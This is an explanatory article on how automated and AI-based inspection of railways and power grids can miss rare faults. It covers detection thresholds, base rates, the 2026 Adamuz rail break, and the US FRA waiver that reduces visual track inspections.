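# How AI monitoring and inspection of critical infrastructure can miss rare, dangerous faults

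## How a dangerous fault gets lost between sensor and inspector

Critical infrastructure means the physical systems that a society cannot do without for long, such as railways, pipelines, power grids, nuclear plants and airports. Operators look for faults through monitoring and inspection. In monitoring, sensors on or near the asset send readings continuously, and an alarm brings someone out to look. In inspection, a person, vehicle or drone examines the asset at intervals and records its condition. Both soon produce more data than staff can look at, so software selects the readings and images that a person needs to see. For decades, most of that software compared measurements with fixed limits. Increasingly, it uses learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules an engineer wrote.

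Such software can miss a real fault (a false negative) or report a fault that does not exist (a false positive, or false alarm). An operator learns that an alarm was false as soon as somebody checks it, but may not learn of a missed fault until a later inspection finds it or the part breaks. The 2018 Camp Fire in California began when a hook failed on a transmission line of the utility PG&E. Idaho National Laboratory's *Drones for Maintenance Inspections* links the failure to inadequate inspection and reports 85 deaths and about $16 billion in damage.

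### Where operators use learned models

Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) runs two diagnostic trains that film the track at up to 120 km/h, and a learned model searches the images for damage. According to Le News, in *How Swiss Rail uses AI to find track defects* (2026), which draws on the broadcaster SRF, the trains cover about 2,000 km of track a month and find as many as 1,500 defects, most of them minor. SBB began experimenting about a decade ago, but the early system made too many errors. The trains collect too much data for people to look at everything. Bulletin's *Künstliche Intelligenz auf Schienen* (2019) reported that SBB's diagnostic vehicles, with up to 18 cameras each, produced about 10 gigabytes per kilometre. At that rate, 2,000 km would produce about 20 terabytes a month.

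Norfolk Southern, an American freight railroad, photographs its trains as they pass through trackside portals at full speed. The portals take roughly 1,000 images of every railcar, and more than 85 algorithms analyse them, according to *Turning Finders into Fixers* by the company's chief executive, Mark George (2026). A newer installation takes about 55 images of each wheel to look for cracks (Previch, *Introducing the Wheel Integrity System*). George credits this system with finding a cracked wheel before it failed, which led to a recall by the supplier. Progressive Railroading, a trade magazine, reports that the company now inspects 78% of its traffic digitally.

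Drones do much of the photography on power grids. *Reducing risks and time of inspection of critical infrastructures* (Vivalda, Vivalda and Vivalda, 2026) lists power lines, pipelines, bridges and wind turbines among the assets that drones inspect with ordinary cameras, thermal cameras or laser scanners. ComEd, the utility for northern Illinois, uses drone images and a machine-learning model to assess the tops of its wooden poles. CBS News still described the programme as a pilot in August (*ComEd's pilot program uses drones, AI to search for damaged power poles*, 2026). The state grid company in Nanjing also monitors its lines continuously with cameras and image recognition. On 28 August 2026, staff responded to an alarm about a crane near a 220-kilovolt line in time to stop the work (紫牛新闻, *AI为南京的输电线路开启了“上帝视角”*, 2026).

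### The steps at which a fault can drop out

Suppose a camera passes a cracked steel part. There are several steps between the camera and a repair crew, and the crack can be missed at any of them.

The sensor may fail to register the fault. A camera records surfaces, so a crack inside the metal does not appear in the picture, and a very fine surface crack may be too small for the camera to resolve. For many methods, the chance of detection rises with the size of the flaw, and engineers plot this relation as a probability-of-detection curve. An inspection method's coverage is the range of fault types it can detect, and the choice of model can narrow this further. SBB's model recognises particular defects in particular parts of the track, and Le News notes that it will not detect a damaged overhead-line mast.

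Even if the crack appears in the image, the system raises an alarm only when a reading or a model score crosses a set level, called the threshold. In a system with a fixed limit, the reading might be a temperature or a voltage. A learned model typically produces a score between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the image resembles the defects in the training data. If the threshold is 0.5, a dirty, badly lit crack that scores 0.45 raises no alarm. Unless the operator keeps the scores, no one can tell afterwards that this image came closer to raising an alarm than one that scored 0.01.

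A crack above the threshold can still get a harmless label. *Deep Learning based Rail Surface Condition Evaluation* (2025) describes a classifier that sorts images of the rail surface into eight severity levels. Level 0 is no damage, level 4 is moderate damage that requires maintenance, and level 7 means the track needs replacing. A level 7 defect labeled 6 will still bring out a crew, whereas one labeled 2 would drop out of the maintenance plan, yet a simple count of correct labels would count each mistake as one error.

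Some systems rank the items instead, and people work down the list until time or money runs out. ComEd, which has more than 1.3 million poles, has a model of this type. Field engineers judged which pole was worse in thousands of pairs of images, and the model learned from their answers to give each pole a health score. According to ComEd's *Driving Innovation* (2026), the scores help its teams decide which poles most urgently need replacement or reinforcement. A ranking doesn't establish that any given pole is safe, and a decayed pole can miss the cut-off just because enough others scored worse.

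ComEd reports "86 percent accuracy compared to human expert agreement" for the model. In an October 2025 press release, ComEd called the same technology 86 percent accurate "in determining necessary pole replacement", a different and larger claim. Neither figure is a detection rate, the share of real faults that a system reports. A model could agree with the engineers on most pairs and still always rank one unusual and dangerous form of decay near the bottom of the list.

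Finally, a person may look at the crack and dismiss it. People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. Human inspection was also imperfect before models began to supplement or replace it. A manager at Bane NOR, Norway's railway authority, told IBM Research that inspectors on foot miss some defects and that information sometimes gets lost between the inspection and the report (*How IBM built an AI model to discover railroad defects*).

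Small losses at each step add up. Suppose each of five steps passes on 95% of the dangerous faults that reach it. Only about 77% (0.95⁵) would then reach a repair crew, so nearly a quarter would be lost even though each step loses just 5%. Real steps will rarely lose equal shares, but a high detection rate for the model alone is still a poor guide to how many faults the whole chain catches.

Some faults are also probably more likely to be lost than others. An edge case is a rare situation or form of fault that the system's designers or training data covered poorly or not at all. Vivalda and colleagues note that image models may need thousands of labelled examples, which well-kept infrastructure does not provide. Bane NOR had about 600,000 images of its track from 2023, but few showed defects. IBM, which built and sells the model, therefore limited it to the defect types with the best data,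 and IBM Research acknowledges that there are others. To find more training examples, the team ran unlabelled images through an earlier version of the model and labelled what it found. This is an efficient way to collect more of the defects a model can already partly recognise, but a poor way to find those it cannot. However, the team also searched places where defects were more likely, such as track near stations. Bane NOR was still validating the model on images from 2024 and 2025 before putting it into service.

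### Screening and advising

How much a miss matters depends on whether a person also examines the items that raise no alarm. An advisory system marks suspicious items, but a person examines every item and can still catch a fault the system missed, at least if the absence of a mark does not make them careless. A screening system decides which items a person will examine. Nobody looks at the cleared items, which are the readings or images the system has judged harmless, so a fault among them cannot be caught before the next inspection.

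Operators seldom use these terms, and their descriptions can leave it unclear whether a person checks what the algorithms don't flag. Norfolk Southern's *Algorithms in Action* says that experts at the company's operations centre review the issues that the algorithms flag, but it doesn't mention anyone looking at the other images. With 1,000 images per railcar, it would be surprising if somebody examined them all.

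SBB and BLS's *ZKE* (2024), a joint document of two Swiss railways, is more explicit about another kind of equipment, the trackside installations that check passing trains for hazards such as shifted loads. It states that current technology cannot guarantee the detection of every hazard. The installations therefore support the train operators' own checks but do not replace them. The statement is about measuring equipment in general, but the reasoning also applies to learned models.

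A system can also supplement an inspection as a whole and still screen for one particular fault. ComEd presents its drone programme as an addition to the traditional inspection, in which crews measure the pole at its base. But decay in the centre of the pole top is visible only from above, so if nobody looks at the images of poles with good scores, the ground crew will not find it either. A system's role can also change over time. IBM and Norfolk Southern both say that their systems will let skilled staff spend less time finding defects and more time on repairs. That may well be a sensible use of scarce staff, but each foot patrol that an operator drops moves the system from advising towards screening.

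### One million images

Dangerous faults are rare, which makes a detector's performance hard to judge from the usual figures. Prevalence is the share of inspected items that have the fault. Norfolk Southern's portals would collect about 1,000,000 images from ten trains of 100 cars. If 100 of those images showed a critical defect, the prevalence would be 0.01%.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 images show a defect. A detector with a 95% detection rate finds 95 of the defects and misses 5. If it also has a false-alarm rate of 2%, it raises about 20,000 false alarms on the 999,900 images without a defect. If the operator then sets a stricter threshold, so that an image needs a higher score to trigger an alarm, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.2% and the detection rate to 80%. A third "detector" never raises an alarm, so it misses all 100 defects.

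| Setting | Defects found | Misses | False alarms | Alarms that are real | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser threshold | 95 | 5 | about 20,000 | 1 in 212 | 98.0% |
| Stricter threshold | 80 | 20 | about 2,000 | 1 in 26 | 99.8% |
| Never raises an alarm | 0 | 100 | 0 | none | 99.99% |

Accuracy, the share of all images that a detector sorts correctly, ranks the three in exactly the wrong order. The useless detector scores highest because it calls every image harmless and almost all of them are.

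The stricter threshold quadruples the misses, but there are strong reasons to choose it. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per alarm, the looser setting takes about 167 hours of work and the stricter one about 17. At the looser setting, the reviewer also looks at more than 200 alarms for each real defect, which is tedious and can make dismissing them a habit. Glancing at a photograph takes less effort than any other response to an alarm. Where each alarm stops a train or sends a crew into the field, 18,000 extra alarms would be unworkable. NCS's *AI-assisted rail defect verification with human-in the loop assurance* (2026), a vendor's product page, lists high false-positive rates among the obstacles to inspecting railways on a larger scale.

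Whether the saving from a tighter threshold is worthwhile depends on the cost of missing a defect. The looser setting finds 15 more defects but raises about 18,000 more alarms, or 1,200 per additional defect. At an assumed $5 per review, each additional defect costs $6,000 to find, which is little for a critical defect that could derail a train. But the operator sees the cost of reviews in this year's maintenance budget and doesn't know that the 15 missed defects exist, so even a careful operator will tend to tighten the threshold.

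Published figures mostly cover alarms that were raised and defects that were found. Norfolk Southern designed its portal algorithms for "high accuracy and very low rates of false positives", according to Georgia Tech's *Digital Inspection Portal Uses AI and Machine Vision to Examine Moving Trains* (2024). When defects are rare, a detector that never raises an alarm meets both aims. The company's algorithms plainly do find defects, but meeting those aims doesn't show how many they miss. The article also reports that technology is the first to detect more than 75% of the defects the railroad identifies, a figure that excludes any defect missed by both the technology and the railroad's staff.

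### The search for an official finding

A single web search in late 2026 returned no official finding that a learned model had contributed to an infrastructure accident by missing a fault. The search did not cover the archives of accident investigators such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, so such a finding may exist.

A true absence would not be very reassuring either. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* borrows its terms from aviation, where an incident is a case in which the risk of an accident substantially increases. A cracked wheel that a model has cleared fits that definition well, but nobody can report it until somebody discovers the crack. The records are also hard to search for such cases. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared that database with the other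 large public collection, the AIAAIC Repository, and found that neither had a field for an incident's cause or severity. The AI Incident Database also lacked one for the affected sector. Reporting is voluntary, and *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of India, concludes that incidents in critical infrastructure are under-reported as a result.

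Even after an accident, an investigator could blame a model's miss only if the operator had kept the earlier image or reading and could show how the model had scored it. Failures of conventional inspection and fixed-threshold systems are much better documented. One example is the rail break that went undetected before the derailment at Adamuz, Spain.

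## The undetected rail break at Adamuz, Spain

At 7:43 pm on 18 January 2026, a high-speed train from Málaga to Madrid derailed at Adamuz, in the province of Córdoba, and collided with a train to Huelva on the neighbouring track. *Railway track broke day before train accident that killed 46* (Blasco and Blackburn, 2026) reports 46 dead and 150 injured. One of the rails had probably broken about 22 hours earlier. The signalling equipment recorded a drop in voltage then, but the voltage stayed above the alarm level, so nobody went to look. The equipment compared the voltage with a fixed limit and did not use a learned model.

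Two bodies are investigating. The Civil Guard, a national police force, is gathering evidence for a judge in Montoro. AITAT, the accident investigation authority that has taken over from the railway commission CIAF, is looking for technical causes and does not assign blame. Neither has finished, so their findings may change.

### The 22 hours before the derailment

Sáiz-Pardo (2026) describes AITAT's reconstruction in *Adamuz accident investigators warn of risk of another tragedy*. At 9:47 pm on 17 January, just after a train run by the state operator Renfe passed, the voltage on one stretch of track fell from 2.182 to 1.540 volts. It stayed at that level until the accident, and 47 trains crossed the site during that time.

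According to *Adamuz train crash* (Barbotta, 2026), the fracture was at a weld between a rail made in 1989 and one made in 2023. Trains can cross such a break for a while because the fastenings still hold the two ends in line, but each crossing can loosen them further. In a note of 23 January, CIAF (2026) said that the rail before the break probably sinks under the weight of the train while the rail after it does not, so the wheel strikes the step between them. CIAF found matching notches on the right-hand wheels of the derailed train and of three trains that had passed at 5:21, 7:01 and 7:09 pm. The marks on the fifth carriage of the derailed train differed from those further forward. CIAF hypothesizes that the rail tipped outwards under that carriage and left the sixth with nothing to run on.

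Ara's *The Adamuz track broke 22 hours before the accident* reports that in April the Civil Guard counted 19 drivers who had crossed the break, one of whom felt a jolt on the right side. That count is hard to reconcile with AITAT's 47 trains, but on either figure almost all the drivers crossed the broken rail without knowing it.

Once the Madrid train had left the rails, nothing could have prevented the collision. In a note of 10 March, CIAF (2026) analysed the trains' data recorders. They show the first symptom at 7:43:29, when a circuit breaker opened on the Madrid train at 205 km/h. Nine seconds later, damage to a set of points turned a signal on the other track red, and the Huelva train's emergency brakes came on at 216 km/h. Its recorder stopped six seconds after that, presumably on impact, with the train still travelling at 204 km/h. AITAT believes finding the break beforehand would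 "in all probability" have prevented the accident.

### How a track circuit works

The voltage came from a track circuit, which detects whether a train is on a given stretch of track. A transmitter at one end feeds a small current into the two rails, and a receiver at the other end measures the voltage. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, diverting most of the current. The voltage at the receiver collapses, and the signalling treats the stretch as occupied. The circuit is fail-safe because a power cut or a severed cable also makes the voltage collapse and turns the signals red, as a train would.

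A broken rail can have that effect too. If the break interrupts the current, the receiver's voltage collapses and the signalling system registers a train on an empty track. Staff go to find out why and discover the break. But current may still flow if the broken ends touch. On electrified lines, the rails also carry current from the trains' motors back to the substation, and the connections built for this can also carry the signalling current around the break. The voltage then falls only partway, or not at all.

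At Adamuz the voltage fell by only 29%, from 2.182 to 1.540 volts. The break was about 25 metres from one end of the 756-metre circuit. Ara reports that the signalling system gives a warning at 0.78 volts, which would have required a loss of 64%. Adif, the state company that runs the Spanish rail network, puts the threshold for an occupied track at 1 volt, a loss of 54%.

A low threshold suits the device's main purpose. A train almost short-circuits the rails, so engineers can set the threshold far below the normal voltage and still detect nearly every train. A higher threshold would catch more partial drops, but the normal voltage also varies because wet ballast lets current leak between the rails, connections corrode, and components age. If any of these pushed the voltage below the threshold, the signals would stop trains unnecessarily.

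### How many broken rails the circuits find

Adif has recorded 44 broken rails on the high-speed network since 2017, according to AITAT. Track circuits detected 18 of them (41%), track workers found 17, and train drivers found 9. Alba (2026), in *Investigadores del accidente de Adamuz concluyen que no hay un sistema*, specifies that these were complete breaks, not just cracks. The transport ministry has acknowledged the 41% detection rate, according to Diario de Navarra's *Adif sabía que había riesgo "catastrófico"* (2026).

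The 41% estimate is rough because it rests on only 44 cases. The 95% confidence interval for the circuits' detection rate, calculated by Wilson's method, runs from about 28% to 56%, which practically rules out a rate of 80%. The interval accounts only for chance, not for differences between lines. If the equipment on the Madrid–Seville line, which runs through Adamuz, detects breaks less reliably than the equipment on newer lines, 41% is too high for that line.

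The total of 44 is probably more reliable than most counts of faults, because a complete break on a busy high-speed line is soon discovered, either when someone finds it or when a train derails. The Adamuz break seems to be missing from the count, since none of the three groups covers breaks discovered through an accident. Adding it as a miss gives 18 misses out of 45 breaks, or 40%.

A circuit that shows nothing unusual is therefore weak evidence that the rail is whole. Suppose a stretch of track has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing a break before anyone checks the circuit. A normal reading lowers that chance only to about 0.6 in 100,000. The chance is low almost entirely because breaks are rare.

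People found 26 of the 44 breaks, and track workers alone found almost as many as the track circuits did. An operator that cut back its foot patrols because track circuits monitor the rails day and night would be giving up a method about as productive as the circuits. Drivers found nine of the breaks, which is less reassuring because a driver usually notices a break by running over it.

### Did the voltage show a break?

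The Civil Guard's April report to the court started a public dispute. According to the police, a maintenance support system called SAM had "passively" registered a voltage change consistent with a break, but the signalling "was not configured to alert automatically due to lack of reliability". That wording suggests that nobody had set up such an alert, rather than that somebody had silenced one, but either way there was no automatic alert that night. The police called the voltage change unusual but said it was still unclear whether the equipment could have produced an alert at all.

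Adif replied that a variation of 0.7 volts can have various causes and doesn't necessarily mean a broken rail. It also argued that the police had misunderstood the equipment, which exists only to locate trains. At a press conference on 13 April, its president, Pedro Marco, said that no system for detecting a broken rail in real time currently exists and that the question is still open in the railway sector, according to Ara's *The president of Adif casts doubt on the Civil Guard's report* (2026).

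Adif is right that track circuits are designed to find trains, and nobody should expect them to find every break. However, Marco's statement is too strong, since by Adif's own count these circuits have found 18 broken rails. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that no existing system *guarantees* that staff will learn of a break before the next train arrives. AITAT has since reached the same conclusion.

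Adif also argued that the drop could have had other causes, but later evidence has weakened that argument. AITAT compared the circuit with the one on the adjacent track and found no similar change there. Rain or cold would have affected both, so the cause was local. The wheel marks also suggest that the rail was broken before the last train arrived, although the earliest marks that CIAF described in January came from a train at 5:21 pm, more than 19 hours after the voltage fell. But most of this evidence became available only after the accident. An engineer who saw the voltage trace on the night of 17 January could have ruled out the weather by checking the other track's circuit, but could not have told a broken rail from a loose cable unless someone walked along the track.

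In November the Civil Guard found that the configuration of the Madrid–Seville line made it impossible to detect a fracture in the outer rail, the one farther from the other track, which is the rail that broke. Alba (2026), in *La Guardia Civil señala que Adif sabía desde 1992 que su sistema*, reports that Adif had known this since 1992. The finding complicates the Civil Guard's own case, because it seems to imply that the circuit could not have recorded the break. Most likely, the current had another path, so the voltage fell without collapsing. The alarm, which had a fixed limit, could not then have detected the break, but anyone who looked at the recorded voltage could still have seen it.

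If breaks in the outer rail usually leave a partial voltage drop, better use of the existing data could find many of them. If the drop at Adamuz was an exception, the circuits can't be relied on to detect these breaks, and only other equipment or more patrols would help. Adif could probably find out which is true by checking any surviving voltage records for the 26 breaks its circuits missed, to see how many left a trace like the one at Adamuz.

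### The earlier warnings and the recommendation

Diario de Navarra reports that Adif received a written warning in 2024 of a "catastrophic" risk that the system would not detect broken rails. The Civil Guard's latest report also concerns Thales, the company that Adif hired to renew the line's signalling. In the headline of *Los investigadores de Adamuz desvelan que el material de la vía era*, El Imparcial says that Adif knew of the danger, but in the passage the newspaper quotes, the police attribute this knowledge to Thales. They explain that the design left the danger out because the project did not require anyone to deal with it. According to the earlier April report, Adif's general specifications call for a system that detects rail breaks, but this installation did not have to meet that requirement.

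If the police are right, Adif and its contractor both knew about the limitation, but neither had the task of addressing it. That would suggest that documenting a system's blind spots is not enough.

There were also chances to prevent the break itself. RTVE's *Los peritos apuntan a la rotura de la soldadura como principal causa* (2026) reports that the court's experts think the most likely cause was a badly made weld combined with settling ground and the dynamic effects of passing trains. The Civil Guard concluded that the weld violated the applicable rules and that the track had an abnormal number of defects, according to RTVE's *La Guardia Civil señala fallos en la seguridad de la vía* (2026). Diario de Navarra's *La Guardia Civil revela que Adif no hizo controles tras renovar Adamuz* (2026) adds that, according to the police, Adif did no checks after renewing the track because it saw no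 sense in them. An inspection train did record anomalies there, even though it ran at only 80 km/h, in breach of the protocols.

AITAT made a first recommendation before its final report. It wants measures that detect a broken rail between one train and the next, according to El Español's *La AITAT cree que el choque de Adamuz fue por una rotura* (2026). The authority says the danger persists because the track circuits still cannot be relied on to reveal a similar fracture. The victims' association has asked a court to halt rail traffic until the operator can show that it is safe (Europa Press' *Víctimas de Adamuz piden judicialmente la paralización del tráfico ferroviario* (2026), 3 December).

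### A rule that would have caught the drop

After an accident, it is easy to find a reading that should have worried someone, so a fairer test is to write down a rule that staff could have applied beforehand and check what else it would have flagged.

This drop stood out because it lasted and did not occur on the adjacent track. A rule could therefore alert maintenance staff whenever the voltage on an empty circuit stays at least 20% below its past-week average for an hour, with no matching drop on the adjacent track. The circuit has to be empty because every passing train also lowers the voltage. At Adamuz, this rule would have produced an alert at about 10:47 pm on 17 January, almost 21 hours before the derailment.

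A single accident can't show which limit is right. A 20% limit looks sensible partly because the actual drop was 29%. An engineer choosing a limit in 2025 might have had good reasons to pick 35%, and the rule would then have missed the drop.

The one-hour wait is also risky because several trains may pass on a busy line before it ends, though it does filter out brief disturbances, which are probably the most common kind. The fastenings at Adamuz held for 47 trains, but those at another break might fail under the third. A rule that requires a lasting change therefore cannot satisfy AITAT's recommendation, which calls for detection before the next train.

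The number of false alarms depends on how often a healthy circuit shows a lasting, local drop for some harmless reason, such as a failing connection. Suppose a network has 5,000 circuits and five broken rails a year (close to Spain's recent average) and, generously, that the rule catches all five.

| Harmless drops per circuit | False alarms a year | False alarms a day | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
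| One in 20 years | 250 | fewer than 1 | 1 in 51 |
| One in 2 years | 2,500 | about 7 | 1 in 501 |
| One a month | 60,000 | about 164 | 1 in 12,001 |

In the first case the rule is well worth using, because a crew would have to walk a few hundred metres of track less than once a day, somewhere in the country, to find five broken rails a year. In the last case it is useless, since no railway could send out 164 crews a day. The Civil Guard's phrase "lack of reliability" could describe either case, so without knowing how often the rule would send out a crew, we can't tell whether leaving the alert out was reasonable or careless. Adif could calculate that figure from its stored voltage records.

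The answer also depends on the response to each alert. Even seven alerts a day across a national network would be intolerable if each one closed the line, but that number may be manageable if a crew only has to check the track during that night's maintenance. A response short of closing the line still has to be effective. Asking the next driver to keep an eye out would not have been enough at Adamuz, where drivers crossed the break at speed and noticed almost nothing.

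### Would a learned model have done better?

A learned anomaly detector could probably improve on the 20% rule. Such a model trains on a long record of ordinary voltages and scores each new reading by how unusual it is. It could learn how each circuit responds to rain and temperature, and so detect smaller drops without raising more false alarms. A good model would very likely have given the Adamuz data from the night of 17 January a high score.

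An anomaly detector could also fail in ways that a simple rule would not. Many detectors keep updating their baseline so that slow changes do not cause alarms. After several hours at 1.540 volts, such a detector might treat the new level as normal, and its anomaly score would fall while the rail was still broken. Spain's high-speed lines have provided only 44 examples of broken rails since 2017, and some may have left no trace in the voltage, so the model could not learn much about what a broken rail looks like. It would detect unusual readings, but most of them would still have harmless causes.

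So someone would have to choose the score at which the model raises an alert, and would face the same trade-off as the engineers who chose a limit in volts. They would also have to decide who receives the alert. SAM had already recorded the voltage drop at Adamuz, and storing a high anomaly score in the same system would have changed nothing if no one was assigned to read it. A signaller can slow the next train within minutes, but has little time to work out whether a strange voltage means anything. A maintenance engineer has time to compare the two tracks, but may not open the list of alerts until the next morning, which would have been early enough at Adamuz.

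## Automated track inspection in the United States and Britain

Engineers designed the track circuits at Adamuz to locate trains, but railways also run machines solely to inspect track. In the United States, these machines have begun to replace some inspections by people. On 5 December 2025, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA, 2025), which regulates railroad safety, granted a waiver that lets railroads halve their visual inspections of main lines if a machine measures the track's geometry every month. Even the track workers' union agrees that the machines find more geometry defects than people do. The dispute is about faults the machines cannot detect, because halving visual inspections gives inspectors half as many chances to find them.

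### What a geometry car measures

A track geometry measurement system (TGMS) uses lasers and other sensors on a railcar, locomotive or road-rail vehicle to record the shape of the track as the vehicle runs over it, usually under a heavy load. The waiver's defect count covers six quantities. Gauge is the distance between the rails, and crosslevel is the difference in their height. Profile is how far a rail deviates vertically from an even line, and alignment is how far it deviates sideways. Warp is the change in crosslevel along the track, and the sixth quantity is the highest speed a curve's geometry allows.

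The federal track standards set fixed limits for these quantities, so the method needs no learned model. The standards also sort track into classes, and a higher class permits higher speeds. If the geometry at some spot is too poor for the track's class, trains must run at a lower class's speed until a crew repairs it. The FRA calls such a fault a TGMS defect. If the speed must fall by two or more classes, the fault is a "multiclass drop" defect, called a severe defect here.

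Many faults are outside this coverage. In *BNSF Railway Company versus Federal Railroad Administration*, Judge Smith (2024) quotes a 2023 letter in which the FRA listed drainage, vegetation, crossties (the sleepers under the rails), joint bars, switches and crossings as things automated inspection "cannot directly detect". The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO (2025), a federation of transport unions, adds ballast, rail wear and vandalism. Tony Cardwell, president of the track workers' union, calls the technology "a glorified tape measure" in The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*.

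The railroads reply that a geometry car detects many of these faults indirectly. Mike Rush of the Association of American Railroads, their trade group, told the same reporters that the system measures "the ultimate performance" of the track. If ties rot or ballast shifts, the rails move, and the measurements show it. This argument is good for faults that deform the track gradually, but much weaker for a part that holds the rails in place until it breaks.

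### What the railroads asked for and what they got

The Association of American Railroads' *TGMS Waiver Petition* (2025) asked for considerably more than the FRA granted.

| | Standard rule | Railroads' request | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | twice a week | twice a month | once a week |
| Geometry measurement | optional | monthly | monthly |
| Limit on all TGMS defects | none | 4.0 per 100 miles tested | 2.0 per 100 miles tested |
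| Limit on severe defects | none | 0.2 per 100 miles tested | 0.1 per 100 miles tested |
| Return to normal inspection | – | after two months over a limit | the next inspection week |
| Time to act on a defect | at once | 72 hours from the test (48 if severe) | 24 hours from validation (at once if severe) |

A trained reviewer must validate the data. Any reading beyond a limit counts as a defect unless the reviewer judges it erroneous, as when the gauge seems to jump at a frog, the part of a switch where one rail crosses another. Someone must then check each defect on site. This default is sensible because it keeps doubtful readings on the repair list. But a reviewer who wrongly rejects a reading removes it from both that list and the figure that the railroad's waiver depends on.

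The deadlines in the last row of the table can't be compared directly because they start at different points. The 72 hours the railroads proposed would have started at the test, whereas the waiver's 24 hours start only when the reviewer validates the data. The FRA requires validation without "unreasonable delay" but sets no limit in hours. According to the petition, the FRA's contractor routinely took more than 48 hours just to report a defect. A railroad that took that long to validate its data could comply with the waiver and still act on an ordinary defect later than the rejected proposal would have allowed.

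The FRA explains most of its changes in its letter. Earlier test programmes most often used weekly visual inspections, and the agency wants railroads to demonstrate that frequency widely before it considers a lower one. It took the two defect limits from an existing BNSF waiver. It refused the two-month grace period because defects above the limits pose a derailment risk that the railroads' proposal did not adequately counter. The petition also listed earlier detection of defects, fewer injuries to inspectors and more efficient operations as benefits, and the FRA replied that it "needs data to confirm these specific conclusions". The waiver is therefore partly an experiment, lasting five years, and after the first year the FRA will consider whether to allow further cuts in visual inspections.

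Railroads must report every derailment on waiver track within 24 hours, however small the damage. If the track caused the derailment, they must also analyse why. The FRA can pause the waiver even if a railroad has met every condition, for instance after such a derailment.

### Why the defect rate fell in the tests

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) began approving test programmes for the largest freight railroads in 2018. BNSF's programme covered 1,348 miles in Nebraska and Wyoming, where inspectors went out between twice a month and three times a week, depending on the track (Stephens, 2024, *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection*). Across all the programmes and waivers, defects found by track geometry measurement systems (TGMS) fell 92%, from 3.08 to 0.24 per 100 miles, according to the petition. FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation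 of improved track and train inspections* describes a nearly fivefold reduction on a Norfolk Southern line between Virginia and Ohio. On BNSF's Chicago–Los Angeles route, severe defects fell 73% after the railroad introduced automated inspection and made repairs, according to the National Association of Manufacturers (2022), which supported BNSF in court.

These are large improvements, but part of the fall probably comes from the way the rate is defined. Suppose that 100 miles of track develop 12 defects a year at an even pace, and crews repair each one as soon as a test finds it. Two tests a year will find six defects each, a rate of 6 per 100 miles tested. Monthly tests will find one each, a rate of 1. The rate is 83% lower with monthly tests, even though the track develops defects just as fast. The more frequent tests are still useful, because the average defect goes undiscovered for two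 weeks instead of three months.

Figures that BNSF Railway (2021) gave to North Dakota's legislature show the same effect in practice. Over three periods, apparently 2018 to 2020, the railroad raised its testing in the state from 9,380 to 14,057 and then 23,212 miles. Defects per 100 miles tested fell from 12.33 to 5.33 and then 2.32, which works out to about 1,157, 749 and 539 defects. The number of defects fell by 53%, which is still impressive but less than the 81% fall in the rate.

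The test track was also unusually good. Its starting rate of 3.08 was about half the industry average of 5.91, so the results may not carry over to worse lines. The tests also provide less evidence about visual inspection than about geometry cars. The petition says they demonstrated that inspecting less than once a week does not compromise safety. The FRA was more guarded in its letter, which reported "potential safety benefits" from automated measurement and noted that several railroads never cut visual inspections below the normal requirement during their tests.

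### The origin of 4.54 and 0.01

Manual inspection reportedly finds 0.01 defects per 100 miles, and automated inspection 4.54. The Hill published both figures in an Associated Press story when the FRA granted the waiver. They had appeared three years earlier in the first ruling on BNSF's dispute with the FRA, *BNSF Railway Company versus Federal Railroad Administration*, where Judge Smith (2023) attributed them to "observation by BNSF".

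The lower figure very likely comes from a count that BNSF submitted to the FRA in 2020. Stephens quotes the count, in which manual inspections found 4,796 geometry defects over 39.2 million miles of track, or 0.012 per 100 miles. Over the same period, geometry cars found 64,657 defects while covering 97% fewer miles, or about 5.5 per 100 miles. The 4.54 figure therefore seems to come from different data, and The Hill ties it to the section of track where BNSF ran its test.

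By BNSF's own totals, machines found 13 times as many defects as inspectors did. The rates per mile make the difference look like more than 400 times, because inspectors cover the same mile about a hundred times a year, and once they have found a defect there, the next passes have nothing left to find. Finding 13 times as many is still a decisive advantage, but it applies only to geometry defects. The inspectors' total of 4,796 doesn't include other defects they found, such as rotten ties or cracked joint bars.

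The first ruling also attributes to the FRA a finding that automated inspection identified 200 defects for every one that people found. BNSF told the agency that automated systems had found 99.5% of its geometry defects in 2019. That is almost the same ratio, so the ruling's figure probably also covers only geometry defects.

Railroads have always been free to run as many geometry cars as they like without a waiver, so even a perfect geometry car would not settle whether people should inspect less. According to the second ruling, the right comparison is between automated inspection with the full number of visual inspections and automated inspection with fewer. In 2024 the court nevertheless ordered the FRA to expand BNSF's waiver, mainly because it found the agency's reasons for refusing inadequate. One of the three judges, James Graves, agreed that the refusal was improper but thought the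 order went too far.

The railroads argue that inspectors who spend less time riding over main lines can give more attention to switches and run less risk of being struck by a train. BNSF reported that it closed lines for inspection 25–30% less. Norfolk Southern said that during its 18-month test it saw improvements in areas where the automated system cannot find faults, because inspectors had more time for them. This last claim matters most because it concerns the faults in dispute, and it deserves a published count.

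### What the union's 26% counts

The union's preferred figure has a similar weakness. The Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) quotes a union publication: "Only 26% of all track related-defects can be detected by ATI" (automated track inspection). A reader would naturally take this to mean that the machines miss three out of four defects.

The figure is a share of defect types. According to SMART-TD (2025), another rail union, Cardwell told Congress in June 2025 that inspectors learn to detect 27 types of defect and that automated inspection can detect about 27% of them. Twelve senators who opposed the waiver wrote in a letter that inspectors look for 17 kinds of problem besides geometry (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2025). Adding the six geometry quantities gives 23 types, and six out of 23 is 26%. Seven out of 27 is also 26%. Either calculation could be the source of the figure,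 and both count a common defect and a very rare one equally.

The share of defect types that a method can detect is a poor measure of how many dangerous defects it will miss. If geometry defects caused half of all track-related derailments, a machine that detected only those would still address half the danger, but if they caused a tenth, the 26% figure would overstate the machine's usefulness. The figure also doesn't measure how reliably inspectors find the other types, since an inspector who is able to detect a decayed tie may still miss it.

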